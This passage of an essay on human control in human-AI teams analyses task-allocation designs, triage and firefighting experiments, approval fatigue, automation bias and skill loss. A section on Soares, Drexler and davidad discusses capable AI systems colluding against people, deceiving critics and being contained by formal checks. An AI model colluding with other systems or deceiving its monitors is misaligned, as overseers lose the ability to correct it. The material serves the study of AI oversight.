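The third premise is the hardest to secure, because it can fail even when the allocator has done everything right. Suppose X1 defines a double charge as two payments of the same amount from the same card on the same day. This definition also covers a parent's payments for two identical train tickets, if they were bought separately. X1 uses it to reproduce the fault, then writes a fix that refunds the second payment and tests that confirm every second payment is refunded. X2 reviews the code using the same definition and reports no defects. The allocator then assigns the approval decision to Ada, with a summary that lists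 1,240 duplicates found, 1,240 refunds prepared and no failed tests.

Everything Ada sees agrees because it all rests on X1's definition. According to Zheng and colleagues, approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and genuinely override or escalate a recommendation. Ada has the right to do all of this, but X2 raised no objections for her to inspect, and nothing in the summary gives her a reason to request a check. A confidence score wouldn't help, since X1's score would be just as high for the train tickets. Zheng and colleagues add that explanations and scores have not reliably improved how well people and AI perform together.

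Van Diggelen and colleagues conclude from cases like this that people should make all moral decisions, and that no autonomous machine behaviour should influence the outcome of one. Taken literally, this would forbid X1 to write the fix, since the code influences whether Ada approves it. A more practical rule would require the approver to have at least some evidence that has not been selected or interpreted by an AI system.

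Ada, for example, could check a random sample of the 1,240 payments against the customers' actual orders. If 5 percent of the planned refunds are wrong, the probability that a sample of 20 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A sample of 45 raises this to about 90 percent. Looking up 45 orders takes less skill than reading the code, and in this case it would tell her more.

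### What speaks for leaving the choice open

Defenders of deferred allocation can object that a person also exercises control by choosing who performs a step, not only by performing it. Van Diggelen and colleagues count handing a decision to another decision maker among the moral decisions a person can make. If Ada is the allocator and assigns an approval to X2 because the change only corrects a spelling mistake in an email, the outcome traces back to her, since she knew the case and what X2 could do.

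This is convincing when somebody really chooses. It is much less convincing if Ada leaves a default setting in place or makes two hundred such choices in a morning. If X1 is the allocator, the trace leads back to whoever gave X1 that job, who may have done so a year ago and did not know about this week's fix.

The defenders can also point out that people can decide in advance. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish *prior control*, which people exercise before the moral problem arises, from *realtime control*, which they exercise as it arises. A guided torpedo makes no moral decision when it hits its target, because people made that decision when they launched it. A naval mine that explodes on recognizing a ship's acoustic signature is a harder case, and so is an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that the boundary is a matter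 of expert judgment. It depends on how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its instructions.

Prior control can satisfy tracking even when no person performs the step, as with Ada's installation script. But not everyone accepts that this is enough. Article 36 denied that setting a mission's parameters gives sufficient control over an attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that scholars are similarly split. One holds that proper planning under NATO's targeting procedures can preserve meaningful control, while others insist that a person must decide shortly before each attack.

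People who decide in advance have time to think, but they know less about the situation in which the machine will act than people who decide on the spot, who may have no time. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore recommend settling as much as possible beforehand and leaving room for late corrections.

For step 4, Ada could write an instruction such as "release the fix if every refund goes to the account that paid, no refund exceeds the duplicated charge, and the total is under $50,000". A script could apply this without interpreting anything, so she would have made the decision herself. If she wrote "release the fix if the risk is acceptable", X2 would make the decision. But Ada hadn't thought of people who buy the same thing twice, so even the precise instruction would let the train-ticket refunds through. They go to the right account and stay within both limits.

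Finally, a division that the company fixes at design time can become wrong. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that training and new technology can expand what people and AI systems can do, and that abilities can also shrink. A model may receive kinds of cases missing from its training data, and drivers with steering assistance may start to speed. A workflow that gives the review to Ben because he was the best reviewer two years ago may now give it to the worst of the four. Deferred allocation lets the company respond to such changes at once.

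But the company could handle slow changes just as well by revising a fixed workflow every few months, with a person approving each new division of tasks. It needs deferral mainly for changes that can't wait for the next revision, such as Ben falling ill or a supplier replacing X1's model overnight.

### Three designs for the payment repair

The company can assign every task in advance, leave every assignment open, or reserve the approval and the rollback for people and leave the other assignments open within the separation rules.

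| | Everything fixed | Everything open | Steps 4 and 6 reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted assignments | 1 | 4,096 | 448 |
| Who approves and decides on a rollback | Whoever the company named | Anyone; an AI system takes at least one of these steps in 3,072 assignments | Ada or Ben |
| Ben falls ill | Work stops at his first step | The other three carry on | 18 assignments remain, and Ada reviews, approves and decides on a rollback in all of them |
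| X1 gets much better or worse | Nothing changes until someone revises the workflow | The allocator can respond the same day | The allocator can respond the same day, except at steps 4 and 6 |
| The allocator takes a dangerous fix for a routine one | No effect, since nobody allocates | X2 may approve it | A person still approves it |

The fixed design protects human control only if the company names people for the right steps. It could instead name X2 as the approver, which would exclude people from every release. If it names Ada or Ben, the company no longer needs the second premise, because nobody has to notice that a case matters. But if that person is absent, the repair can stop while customers keep paying twice.

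If no tasks are assigned in advance, all three premises have to hold every time. An allocator that chose at random would give the approval, the rollback or both to an AI system in three cases out of four, and one that prioritized speed would probably do so more often.

Reserving steps 4 and 6 removes the need for the second premise where it matters most and keeps most of the flexibility. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend something close to this, with a division of tasks that can change with circumstances while people make the moral decisions. It is the best of the three designs for this repair, but it doesn't guarantee the third premise by itself. The separation rules help by requiring a person to write or review the fix in all 448 assignments. But in half of them, X1 or X2 performs step 1 and can introduce the wrong definition of a double charge before any person is involved. The company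 could prevent this by having a person confirm the definition before coding starts.

The reserved design also depends on someone correctly identifying the safety-relevant steps. If the approver merely relies on the review, a company that reserved only steps 4 and 6 has unknowingly left an important decision open.

### Soares's objection to dividing powerful AI into roles

X1 and X2 make ordinary mistakes. It is harder to know whether dividing the work would still protect people if the AI systems were far more capable than Ada and Ben and did not share their goals. Drexler's model, in which separate systems propose, criticize and carry out plans, is meant to make such systems safe to use.

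Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected this approach in July 2022. He presented his objection as a dialogue with an "imaginary Eric" and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one. He argued that if developers split AI into narrow services, they may fail to capture what makes intelligence powerful, and the services will be too weak to matter. Otherwise, one of the services will contain enough general intelligence to raise the whole *alignment problem*, the problem of getting a system to pursue what its makers intend, and dividing the work will have moved that problem into one role without solving any of it.

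He objects because he expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which a system's abilities begin to extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. He also doubts that the divided systems would have enough time. Other developers will build undivided systems, and he thinks these will become dangerous before the divided ones can protect anybody.

Drexler escapes the first half of the dilemma, because *The Open Agency Model* allows very capable systems in every role, and he accepts that nobody may be able to trust them. Safety is supposed to come from how hard it would be for such systems to collude against people. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he restates the conditions that make collusion easy: few participants, similar histories and aims, free communication, repeated dealings, and plans that succeed even if some participants refuse to join. Developers can arrange the opposite,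 with many different systems, narrow channels between them, and critics that can each expose a deception on their own.

Davidad gives a different reply in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft he now describes as largely outdated by his later programme, Safeguarded AI. He accepts the second half of the dilemma and places the dangerous system in the role that makes plans. People would understand and approve a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, along with a formal statement of what any plan must achieve and avoid. A checking program would then have to prove that a plan meets the statement before anyone used the plan. Untrusted AI systems could speed up the search for a proof, but they couldn't get the checker to accept a false proof.

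This addresses the worry about deception, but much then depends on whether the formal statement is correct. A checker could prove that the fix refunds every duplicate exactly once, and the parent with two train tickets would still get a refund for one of them, because the definition of a duplicate is wrong. davidad believes that if one of his assumptions is false, people will find out before deployment. That is more plausible if the problem is that nobody can find a proof than if the specification omits something nobody thought of.

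He also concedes part of Soares's charge. His plan avoids the central problem if that problem is to build a system humanity would be happy to defer to forever, and he offers the plan as a way to gain time until someone solves it. Neither reply does much to address undivided systems built by others. Drexler says safety would require making catastrophically dangerous goals impossible to achieve, and that this may take more human coordination than is easy to get.

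davidad finds Drexler's arguments about collusion convincing, but only for large and carefully designed groups of systems. With only two systems, as when one argues against the other before a judge, he expects the probability of collusion to approach certainty as they become more capable. X1 and X2 nearly meet the conditions Drexler lists as dangerous, because there are two of them, they share the same training, and they deal with each other on every repair.

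Drexler's reply therefore limits what the company can leave to an allocator. His argument works only if the system that proposes a plan differs from the systems that criticize it, and an allocator free to choose can give both roles to instances of one model because they are the cheapest or have the best record. The company can leave open which system takes each role, but it has to require in advance that the proposer and the critic be trained differently. If only X1 and X2 are available, it can meet that rule only by giving Ada or Ben one of the roles.

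## Experiments with people and AI systems sharing a task

The case for deferred allocation assumes that somebody will notice when a decision needs a person, and that the person who receives it can then make a real decision. Researchers have tested parts of this by pairing people with an AI agent in a simulated hospital or a simulated burning building. The three main studies come from overlapping teams at TNO, a Dutch research institute, and Delft University of Technology. Because the teams overlap and tested their own designs, agreement between their results is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate groups would be.

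### Drawing who does the moral work

A *team design pattern* is a reusable description of how people and AI systems share a kind of task. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams*, adapted a pictorial notation for such patterns to moral decisions. They wanted people from different fields to be able to discuss a design without first learning a technical language.

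A pattern is drawn as a series of frames, a little like a comic strip. In each frame, figures for people and AI agents lift blocks that represent pieces of work, red for moral work and blue for the rest. Two figures lifting one block do that work jointly. Blocks with a patterned fill represent indirect work, such as supervising or handing over, which helps the team without bringing it closer to its goal. When the division of work changes, an arrow leads to a new frame, and a dashed line from one of the figures to that arrow shows who starts the change.

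For step 6 of the payment repair, the first frame could show X1 lifting a blue block, which stands for comparing this week's failed payments with an ordinary week's, while Ada stands by. In the second frame, Ada lifts a red block, which stands for choosing between the two versions. If the dashed line starts at Ada, she watches the service and steps in when she sees fit, but if it starts at X1, she decides only when X1 calls her. The two drawings are otherwise almost the same, so the dashed line is the most useful part of the notation for identifying the allocator.

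The first pattern in the 2020 paper gives people all the moral work, including *moral supervision*, which means recognising that a situation has become a moral one. For example, surveillance drones might search an area on their own while an operator watches for when a drone is about to profile or warn somebody. An operator with too much to watch lacks the overview to decide well. An operator with too little to do becomes drowsy and misses some of these moments, so the drones make the decisions by default, even though the pattern assigns them to a person.

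Someone also has to choose each block's colour. Defining a double charge at step 1 looks like routine blue work, but X1's definition would have refunded a parent for one of two train tickets.

### Triage with too few beds

In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) simulated triage, the sorting of patients by the care they will get, in an emergency unit during a pandemic. Participants sent each patient to intensive care, a hospital ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited for a decision. Seven health professionals took part in November 2020. Four had done triage as volunteers and three worked in hospitals. They thought aloud during the task and answered questions about it in interviews.

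Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) used a similar simulation in February 2021 with 21 people who had higher education and no medical background. In both studies, participants worked through four rounds of 16 patients:

| Round | The person | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Triages every patient | Takes no part |
| Advice | Triages every patient | Shows statistics and recommends care |
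| Division | Triages some of the patients | Triages the others |
| Autonomy | States some moral preferences beforehand, then watches | Triages every patient |

Both papers call the third arrangement "dynamic task allocation", but they differ in who allocated the tasks. In the 2021 study, the agent proposed the division and the person could overrule it. In the later study, the person assigned patients to the agent, which could hand some back. The 2021 study therefore provides some evidence about AI allocators, while the later one is mostly about human allocators. Neither study tested an allocator that nobody could overrule.

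Van der Waa and colleagues argue that an agent needs only a limited model of human values to recognise a moral decision, but a much richer one to make it. An agent that finds two patients in need of intensive care and one free bed can tell that there is a dilemma without knowing who should get the bed. This is a good reply to the worry that an allocator must do most of the work of deciding a case before it can tell whether the case matters. The reply works here because the shortage of beds makes the dilemma obvious, whereas a one-line change to how refunds are rounded may matter without any such sign.

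Even in triage, the visible sign can be misleading. In the later study, the agent scored each patient by adding the severity of their symptoms (1, 2 or 3) to a priority between −1 and +1. The priority was the average of five values, for fitness, age, profession, gender and marital status, and depended partly on the participant's own stated preferences. Patients who scored 3 or more went to intensive care if there was a bed, those who scored at least 2 but less than 3 went to a ward, and the rest went home.

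Van den Bosch and colleagues give the example of a participant who would favour older people, women, married people and care workers. Two patients have the same moderate symptoms and the same low fitness. A single male librarian of 28 scores 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 and goes home, while a married nurse of 62 scores 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 and gets a ward bed. The agent handed patients back to the person when their scores differed by 0.5 or less, and alerted the person when a shortage of beds forced it to give someone less care than it had intended. These two scores differ by 1.4, so the agent would not hand these patients back under the first rule. But the whole difference comes from age, sex, marriage and job, and many people would want a person to decide in such cases. The rule can miss morally serious decisions because it checks only how close the scores are.

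### Advice from ten laypeople

Five of the seven health professionals liked the advising agent best, and six liked the autonomous agent least. They felt adequately in control when the agent only advised, because they made every decision themselves.

The participants said they took the agent's agreement as confirmation. When it disagreed, many took that as a sign to change their minds, and one explained that "all those other doctors probably know best". But van der Waa and colleagues had based the advice on the judgments of ten non-experts, who had assigned care to the same patients without any limit on beds. Trained people were thus deferring to laypeople who had solved an easier problem, yet they felt in control.

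Seven interviews are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that it can happen even in the design that seems safest in theory, where a person makes every moral decision. Explanations were supposed to prevent it, but the professionals hardly read them under time pressure. One said of the autonomous agent that reading a single explanation meant missing the decisions on three other patients.

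When the agent divided the patients between itself and the professionals, the professionals found that their decisions still depended on the agent's. If it gave away the last intensive-care bed, they could no longer give that bed to one of their own patients. Most therefore felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own, and found this too much work to control the situation properly. Two relied on the agent instead, and one deliberately left patients with it so that those patients would get care sooner. The paper counts seven opinions on this round, although a technical fault kept one person out of it. All the professionals valued the right to overrule the agent.

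Participants also felt slightly less responsible for the patients when they shared the work, averaging 4.16 out of 5, compared with 4.58 with the advising agent. That difference means little because there were so few participants and they all did the rounds in the same order. Their reaction to the autonomous agent was much clearer. They said they did not feel responsible for its decisions at all, even though it was applying preferences they had stated themselves.

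### Three measures of control

Van den Bosch and colleagues split meaningful human control into three parts so they could measure it. *Subjective control* is whether the person feels in control. *Normative control* is whether the team's decisions follow an outside authority's guidelines. *Moral control* is whether the decisions follow the person's own values.

Each participant first worked alone and then went through the other three rounds in random order. The results were as follows:

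| Measure | How they measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective control | Ratings of four statements, such as one about keeping an overview | No significant difference between rounds (χ² = 6.17, 19 people) |
| Subjective control | Contentment with four decisions picked at random and shown again | No significant difference (χ² = 3.74, 21 people) |
| Normative control | Share of decisions that a medical expert had judged to fit the guidelines | 54 percent overall; highest when person and agent divided the patients (F = 18.79, p < 0.05) |
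| Moral control | Average fit with the person's stated preferences, from −1 to +1 | −0.02 alone, 0.12 with advice, −0.22 with division, −0.14 with autonomy; no different from zero |

Felt control did not differ significantly between a round in which people made every decision and one in which they made none. This could mean that people are poor judges of their own control, but it is weak evidence either way. Differences this large would arise by chance about 10 percent of the time, and a study of 19 people could easily miss a moderate effect. Van den Bosch and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their measures of subjective control are sensitive enough to tell the designs apart. The differences they found were in how believable and enjoyable people found the task and how heavily the moral choices weighed on them, none of which measures control. The task weighed on people significantly less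 when the agent decided everything than in any other round.

The guideline result favours sharing work at run time more than any other result in these studies. Dividing the patients between the participant and the agent led to better adherence to the guidelines than advice, autonomy or working alone. The comparison with working alone is doubtful because everybody did that round first and had less practice. The comparison with autonomy has a different problem, because the agent's formula can let a participant's preferences override the guidelines. Suppose a severely ill patient of average age is quite fit, but has a sex, job and marital status to which the participant gives low priority. The patient's priority is (0.5 − 1 − 1 − 1) / 5 = −0.5, the score is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the agent sends the patient to a ward, although the guidelines call for intensive care. Some of the autonomous agent's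 violations may therefore have come from following the participant's preferences, and a better formula might have avoided them without any person stepping in.

The expert, an ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience, judged each patient separately without knowing how many beds were free, so participants could lose points for good planning if they kept a bed for a sicker patient they expected later. The measure also covers the team's decisions as a whole, so a participant who left the difficult patients to an agent that followed the rules would look as much in control as one who had thought about each of them. Van den Bosch and colleagues call compliance a weak measure because a team can follow the guidelines by coincidence.

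The measure of moral control failed altogether. Van den Bosch and colleagues blame the questionnaire, which asked people bluntly whether, for example, married patients should have priority, without making them think about it. The scoring seems at least as much at fault. If a participant favoured married patients, sending a married patient home counted as a violation of the participant's values, even if the patient was only mildly ill. In the autonomous round, the agent's decisions scored −0.14, even though its formula included the participant's stated preferences. Since the measure didn't detect preferences the researchers had programmed in, it was unlikely to detect the ones a person holds.

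These studies also led Van den Bosch and colleagues to suggest that prior control contributes little to meaningful human control. But the participants instructed the agent only by answering a few questions about age, gender, marital status and profession. The health professionals didn't feel that filling in the questionnaire gave them any control, and they were probably right. Ada's instruction to release a fix only if every refund goes to the account that paid gives far more detail about what she wants. The studies didn't test a careful instruction written by somebody who knows the work.

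### An allocator that predicts moral sensitivity

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested something closer to deferred allocation with an AI allocator. Each of the 72 participants worked with a firefighting agent to search two simulated burning buildings for victims, with up to 15 minutes per building. Whenever a difficult decision came up, such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue someone, the agent predicted how morally sensitive it was on a scale from 0 to 6. If the prediction exceeded a threshold, the agent passed the decision to the participant. Otherwise, the agent kept the decision. Participants could take any decision back or give any decision to the agent.

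The predictions came from a survey in which 54 people rated situations that Verhagen and colleagues had drawn up with the Rotterdam fire brigade. For a decision to send in a firefighter to rescue a victim, the formula was

*M = 6.47 − 0.05R − 1.91L − 0.48D*

*R* is the number of minutes the building can still burn before it collapses. *L* is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold, *D* is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire, and each is otherwise 0. With 40 minutes left, a high temperature and a victim near the source, *M* = 6.47 − 2.00 − 0.48 = 3.99. The version of the agent with a threshold of 3.5 would pass this decision to the person, while the version with a threshold of 5.0 would keep it. With 20 minutes left and a victim far from the source, *M* rises to 5.47, and both versions would pass the decision to the person.

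The formula for another decision, whether to send firefighters in to find the source of the fire, shows how such an allocator can go wrong. One known victim in the building adds 3.76 to the sensitivity, but several victims add only 3.26. With 100 minutes left and a temperature close to the threshold, the formula gives 5.34 for one victim and 4.84 for several. The more autonomous agent would then consult a person about risking firefighters for one victim but decide alone when there were several. This could not happen in the experiment, where the decision always came up with 120 minutes left. The result is probably an accident of the survey, but nobody would notice the problem by watching the agent handle ordinary cases.

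The two thresholds produced very different divisions of the work:

| | More autonomous agent | Less autonomous agent | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions passed to the person | 18.6% | 70.6% | |
| How often people let the agent's allocations stand | Less often | More often | 0.63 |
| Trust in the agent's morality (0 to 7) | 5.44 | 5.81 | 0.36 |
| Stated agreement with its allocations | Lower | Higher | 0.33 |
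| Meaningful human control (0 to 100) | 46.9 | 50.6 | 0.26 |
| Trust in its competence (0 to 7) | 5.65 | 5.92 | 0.11 (not significant) |

Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed that the agents differed, although one gave them nearly four times the share of decisions that the other did. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the more autonomous one, and 5 had no preference. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people would rather be more involved than have a more autonomous agent. The figures for trust and agreement support this, but nearly half the participants noticed no difference between the agents and so could not have preferred one. Failing to notice also matters in practice, because if the company raised X1's threshold for calling Ada, she might not realise that she was now making far fewer decisions.

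The score for meaningful human control deserves some suspicion. It combines five measures: how much control people felt they had exercised, how well they knew the situation, how well they understood the agent, how correctly they intervened, and how responsible they felt. The final score is the lowest of the five, so a person with 90, 80, 40, 90 and 70 gets 40. Using the lowest is sensible in principle, because understanding an agent perfectly is of little use to someone who never intervenes.

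But the fourth measure, intervention, worked differently for the two agents. With the more autonomous agent, participants lost points if they failed to take back a sensitive decision. With the less autonomous one, they lost points only if they moved a decision that the agent had allocated properly, so someone who never changed an allocation scored 100 percent. Intervention was the lowest of the five measures in 19 percent of cases with the more autonomous agent and in 1 percent with the other. Part of the difference in the final score therefore comes from how Verhagen and colleagues set up the scoring. The difference is also small, at less than four points out of 100.

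The less autonomous agent also had a drawback. The sense of having exercised control, which included keeping an overview and coping with time pressure, was more often the weakest measure with this agent (26 percent of cases, against 12 percent). The health professionals in the triage study had the same problem. People who are sent more decisions have more authority, but they give each decision less attention.

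### How often people took decisions back

Verhagen and colleagues tested whether the threshold in deferred allocation matters less when people can take decisions back. In their survey, people began to feel uncomfortable with an agent making the decision at a predicted sensitivity of 4.2. The more autonomous agent kept every decision up to 5.0, so participants should have taken back those between 4.2 and 5.0, but on average they took back 27 percent of them.

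Out of 100 such decisions, participants with the right to intervene would return 27 to a person on average, while a threshold of 4.2 would have sent practically all of them to a person without anyone having to intervene. The designers' advance choices protected these decisions much better than participants' interventions during the work. Participants also varied widely (the standard deviation was 30 percentage points), so a company can't assume that its own supervisor will intervene often.

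It is somewhat uncertain which decisions people ought to have taken back, because 4.2 is only the point at which survey respondents became uncomfortable. The researchers recruited participants at their university and among personal contacts, and most were highly educated and under 35. Professional firefighters might intervene more, because they would know when the agent was about to make a mistake, or less, because they would be busier. Everyone was using the system for the first time, and the study lasted about an hour.

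Explanations changed how often people overrode the agent. One group saw only the situation, the options, the allocation and the predicted sensitivity. A second group also saw how much each feature of the fire had contributed to the prediction, and a third saw the possible good and bad consequences of both options. The third group overrode the agent's allocations more often than the others (effect size 0.34). With the more autonomous agent, this group took back a growing share of decisions as the sensitivity rose above 4.1, while the share stayed flat in the other two groups.

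This suggests that people step in when they can see what is at stake, and that showing them how the agent reached its number does not help much. If X1 kept the decision on a rollback, the message "300 customers may be paid someone else's refund" would probably bring Ada to her desk sooner than a chart of the factors behind a risk score. However, the overall connection between the type of explanation and people's behaviour was weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the explanations did not significantly affect trust or the score for meaningful human control.

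The explanations in the experiment also had an advantage they would not have in practice. Verhagen and colleagues knew how the simulated fires behaved and wrote the possible consequences by hand in advance. A working agent would have to predict the consequences itself. If X1 keeps a decision because it has overlooked a danger, its explanation will leave out that danger too. Explaining consequences can therefore help with decisions an agent should not make only if the agent recognizes their importance.

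### Giving a task back for ten minutes

In these experiments, a decision went to a person because it was difficult or sensitive. An allocator can also give people work because of its effect on them, as Tomašev and colleagues proposed to preserve human skills. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports an experiment that supports a version of this idea. Participants flew a simulated aircraft for three 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system handled the engines, and they were supposed to notice when that system failed.

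For the first 40 minutes, all groups missed many of the failures. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes and then gave it back to the automation. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took it over. The remaining participants left the engines to the automation throughout. After the ten minutes, both groups in which people had taken over the task detected significantly more failures than before.

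Tasks were allocated by a timetable in one group and by a fixed test of performance in the other, so the benefit didn't depend on anyone recognising an important case. The researchers knew when the automation had failed and could count how often people noticed, which is more solid evidence than how much control people felt they had. For the payment repair, the result suggests giving Ben some reviews that X1 could do just as well, so that he and Ada are better able to spot a bad fix later.

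How much this would help is uncertain. Watching engine gauges is simpler than judging code, and the engine failures came often enough for researchers to measure detection within an hour and a half. An approver who sees four dangerous fixes a year would need the benefit of practice to last for months, but the experiment followed people for only about 40 minutes after they handed the engines back.

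## How a system in use settles who does what

The participants in the engine experiment resumed the task because it was returned to them according to a timetable or a performance test. Few workplaces have a similar arrangement. A workflow can let any performer do a step, but the same one may still end up doing it every time without anyone having decided that it should.

The *nominal allocation* of a step is who performs it according to the specification, and the *actual allocation* is who determines its result in practice. If the workflow names Ada as the approver at step 4 of the payment repair, but she releases whatever X2 recommends, she is the nominal approver and X2 is the actual one. Several ordinary causes can create this gap or permanently shift an open step to the AI, and some are much easier to undo than others.

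### Default settings

A system's default settings determine who does what unless the user changes them. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user to approve commands and changes to files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on three of its plans would instead send each action to a classifier, a model that blocks actions it rates as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. The user goes back to approving actions one by one only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

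Users who had never changed the setting received a notice, and from then on the classifier decided which of the agent's actions to send them for approval. This changed who handled approvals, even though the users and the coding model stayed the same.

Users also create their own defaults. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. A "don't ask again" button has a similar effect, because the user approves later commands while thinking only about the current one. If Ben clicks it while X1 is working on the test copy, the permission may still apply when X1 gets access to the live service.

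This cause is the easiest to reverse. An administrator can fix the default for a whole company, and the company can make every permission expire when the case closes.

### More work than people can check

By August 2026, the agents Anthropic's employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees, according to an internal study the company published in October. A Russian report on the study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), adds that in some teams, reading everything the agents produced could take more than half the working week. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* had reported that human code review was limiting the company's output.

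Suppose Ben has ten hours a week for reviews and a careful review takes half an hour, so he can review 20 fixes a week. If X1 writes 80, Ben can spend seven and a half minutes on each, review 20 carefully and let the other 60 through unread, or review 20 and make the other 60 wait. The first two options leave most of the decisions to X1, even though Ben is still officially the reviewer.

Making fixes wait keeps the decisions with Ben, but it looks wasteful. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents in Anthropic's study spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. People spent some of that time thinking and were probably away for some of it. A manager who sees only the 80 percent figure will want to reduce it, and the quickest way is to have agents stop asking for human input.

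Extra reviewers would help here, as would a limit on unfinished work, such as a rule that X1 may not start another fix while five are waiting for review. With that limit, the company would get fewer fixes, but somebody would read them.

### Routine approval

People also stop checking even when they have enough time, if nearly everything they check is harmless. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous and each takes 20 seconds to read properly. A user would have to read for about five and a half hours to catch each dangerous command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what results, when people click "approve" without paying close attention.

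Before changing the default, Anthropic measured how much protection manual approval gave. Users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, but that rate alone is weak evidence because most commands are safe. The company therefore had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

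The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Adding human approval to the classifier would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. These testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing at stake, so a company's engineers may do better. Anthropic also sells the product and had an interest in the outcome. But the gap between the testers and the classifier is so large that these flaws are unlikely to explain all of it.

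Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of the individual commands. People may reject a plan because they want something different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable as measures of vigilance. Still, the difference suggests that asking people fewer, larger questions could help them stay vigilant. Ada is more likely to think about a request to refund 1,240 payments than about the four hundredth command of the afternoon.

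### Undue reliance on the machine's answer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. A person can follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Unlike routine approval, this can happen to people who examine every case attentively, such as the health professionals who changed their triage decisions to match advice based on ten laypeople's judgments.

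In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms after seeing a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it.

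The usual countermeasure is for the person to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. At step 3 of the repair, Ben would write his own list of defects before opening X1's. If the lists differ, somebody has to find out why. But this requires Ben to do a full review, which saves the company none of his time, so the measure is practical only for the most important steps.

### Loss of skill

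Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described the slowest of these causes in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the ordinary work and expect the operator to take over when the automation fails. The operator gets out of practice without the ordinary work, and then has to handle a situation that is harder than usual. Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned from manual operation, which their successors will have had no chance to learn.

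A 2025 medical study suggests that the decline can be quick. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI aid. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, and it can't show whether the doctors would have regained their earlier detection rate with practice.

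Bainbridge's point about successors also applies to offices. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of juniors among the technical staff whom Anthropic hired fell from 27 to 9 percent. The company was growing fast and changing in other ways, so AI may not be the cause, but fewer people there are learning the work from the bottom. A law firm that Anthropic interviewed for a report in November 2026 noticed that its junior lawyers had learned by writing first drafts, some of which AI now wrote. According to a Japanese summary, HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, the firm responded by having juniors and seniors correct the AI's drafts together.

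That is a sensible repair, though correcting a draft is different practice from writing one from scratch. Lost skill also takes far longer to restore than a setting. A company can put Ben back on reviews in a minute, but if he has not reviewed code for two years, it may take months before his reviews are useful.

### How a run of AI steps absorbs its neighbours

So far each step has moved to the AI separately. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) explains why steps may instead move in groups. It models a firm that wants to complete a fixed sequence of steps with as little human working time as possible.

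A person can do a step by hand in a known amount of time, or write an instruction for the AI and check the result, repeating this until an attempt succeeds. If each round takes the person *t* minutes and the AI succeeds with probability *q*, the expected number of rounds is 1/*q*, so the step takes an average of *t/q* minutes of the person's time. The firm can also let the AI run several steps in a row, a *chain*, and have a person check only the last result. An attempt then succeeds only if every step does, so the expected time is the checking time for the last step divided by the product of all the success rates.

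Their main example has three steps:

| Step | Done by hand | Done by AI, with a check | Cheaper by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 / 0.95 = 26.3 | Person |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 / 0.3 = 11.7 | Person |
| Third | 8 | 4 / 0.9 = 4.4 | AI |

If the firm assigns each step to whoever can do it at lower cost, the total cost is 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4. If the AI does all three steps and a person checks only the final result, the total is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6. The second arrangement costs less than half as much, even though it gives the AI a step that it fails seven times out of ten.

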